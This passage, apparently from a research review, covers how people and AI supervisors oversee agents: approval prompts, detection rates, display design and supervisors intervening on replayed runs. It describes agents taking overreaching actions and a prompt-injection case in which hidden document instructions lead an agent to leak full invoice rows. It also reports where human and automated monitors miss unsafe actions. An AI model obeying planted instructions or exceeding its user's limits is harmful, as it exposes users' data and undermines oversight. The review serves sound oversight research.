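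It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved so often. Those who chose "never" received fewer prompts, so the people who did see prompts may have been less cautious, but the group as a whole also blocked less. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already handled the risk, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

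The comparison was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among the originally randomized participants, the rules still blocked 25 percentage points less than approving each action did, although only 16 of those people had written rules. The difference between rules and automated review was less certain in the full sample.

### Why detection rates differ so much

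In Yan's study, people who had to approve or reject each action let through 40% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants also allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

Part of the gap may come from what counts as an error. Some of Yan's overreaching actions were matters of taste, which people could refuse without technical knowledge. When asked about each action, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, whereas a tester had to understand a command. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to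 do, so the subject was fresh in their minds.

The number of prompts is probably a smaller factor. Yan's participants saw 18 at most, but Anthropic's testers did badly even near the start. How often something is wrong may matter more. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study overreached, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) kept the share of unsafe requests at one half and varied what people saw. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the final request alone gives no sign of a problem.

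The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design, who made 12 decisions each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
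| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information therefore helps, but reviewing it takes time. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour. Even the people who saw only a short description refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. This may be because half the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to keep looking, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's trial is more realistic in that respect, and the other two studies probably make human review look better than it is.

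### Clearer displays

The one-sentence summary in Hossain and colleagues' study adds no facts to the full log, so comparing the two designs shows the effect of organisation alone. The adjusted difference favoured the summary by 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on how several steps connected, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

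A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

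*When Should Users Check?* (2025) had 48 people confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. This cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Finding an error halfway leaves less work to redo, so the time saved doesn't show that people caught more errors.

### AI supervisors on replayed runs

An AI supervisor doesn't get tired, but it could spoil a good run by intervening unnecessarily. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of intervening. They recorded agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A second model then followed each run and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

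After a replacement, the original agent continued on its own from that point five times. The researchers also had it continue five times from its original action, because an agent sometimes recovers by luck on a second attempt. The score subtracts that luck:

Effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Five supervisors each saw 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. On the failing runs, each supervisor raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. Each intervened in one to eight of the successful runs, with an average effect of zero to +0.8 points, so false alarms did no harm on average. Unlike Anthropic's check, these supervisors could read the records the agent had read, so they could notice a wrong amount as well as a dangerous command.

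A single correction can still make an agent less likely to succeed. In a separate test, models diagnosed failed runs. In one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed changing a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent had succeeded in three of five continuations from its original action, but in none after the change.

GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it diagnosed failed runs afterwards, but by only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. When supervising live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another record, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two.

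The supervisors had favourable conditions, since seven in ten runs were heading for failure and the researchers had kept only failures that the agents repeated reliably. The agents were small models working in one simulated company. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash intervened in every failing run and 12% of the successful ones. At those rates, if only one run in 20 were failing, it would interrupt more than two successful runs for each failing one. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tried on coding agents missed most of the lost runs, which suggests that results depend heavily on what a supervisor knows about the task and when it can act. No people acted as supervisors in ReplayRCA, so its scores can't be compared with human ones.

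### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation. The operator still has to handle the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't, but is now badly prepared for them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, with agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users have to follow a long, fast stream of plans, tool calls and results while also pursuing their own goals, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests. They also get less practice at the skills that would help them recognise a mistake, because the agent does the underlying work.

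The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward that style, and the next model's mistakes will be harder to notice. This risk is plausible, but the paper has no experiment showing that it has happened with agents.

The evidence for the main argument is uneven. Anthropic's trial provides evidence that people become less attentive within a session. A lasting loss of skill is a stronger claim, and much of the evidence for it comes from older automation, studies of chatbots and self-reports. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse than other people at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Yu and colleagues recorded a change in reviewers' behavior, which may not reflect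 a change in their ability. A better test would follow people for months, compare agent users with non-users, and regularly measure how many planted errors each group can find without help.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, the first of which is that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. *Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence that people can learn. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that gain, and in ordinary work reviewers don't get a list of the defects they missed.

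Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools and explanations to solve the problem, but point out that reading explanations takes attention, which is already short, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The display that made people more confident but hardly more accurate supports their argument. Hossain and colleagues' results are more encouraging, at least for people who have only a dozen decisions to make.

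The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once models reliably do what people want. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human ratings can't produce them if the raters aren't paying attention. Anthropic's trial is a more immediate challenge to human oversight, because an existing automated check caught far more than people did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, on matters that don't require judgement. They don't say what people should still approve if a machine also does better on some questions of judgement.

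### Which remedies researchers have tested on agents

The paper proposes six groups of remedies. Other researchers have tested some of them on agents, mostly those that change the software:

| Remedy | Examples | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; require approval before serious actions | Ordinary approval did badly in Anthropic's trial; the more demanding versions lack a direct test |
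| Better-designed decisions | Limits set in advance, automated checks, clearer displays | Mixed: Yan's rules blocked less, Anthropic's check caught more, and clearer displays had uncertain effects |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Track review times and refusals; plant known errors | Anthropic's planted command measured attention but did not test how to improve it |
| Training and practice | Work without AI; learn which errors to expect | Detection rose after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me*, with no comparison group |
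| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | No direct test in these experiments |
| Role design | Choose expert reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Better programmers caught more defects, but nobody tested different ways of assigning the role |

Srinivasan and colleagues did test role design by naming a safety lead, but their lead was itself an AI agent.

Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers would be fairly easy to test. A company could randomly assign reviewers to different schedules, plant harmless errors in the agents' work and compare how many each group found. Planted errors could also show a company when a reviewer needs a rest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know their score matters may refuse harmless actions to be safe, so a test would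 have to count those refusals too.
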